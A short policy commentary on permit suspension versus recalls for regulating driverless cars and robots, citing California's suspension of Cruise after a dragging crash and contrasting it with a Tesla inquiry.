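California was able to take Cruise's driverless cars off the road 22 days after the dragging crash because it could suspend the company's permits. The comparison with the Tesla inquiry is imperfect, since that inquiry concerns driver assistance in a very large number of private cars and not a single crash of that kind. But it suggests that much of a permit's value lies in the regulator's power to withdraw it, even if the regulator's first check of the evidence was poor.

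The case for relying on recall is weaker for robots. A robotaxi company can report crashes and miles, and can update every car remotely. Most robots that work near people have no public record of hours in use, and many belong to small employers who may never install a fix.
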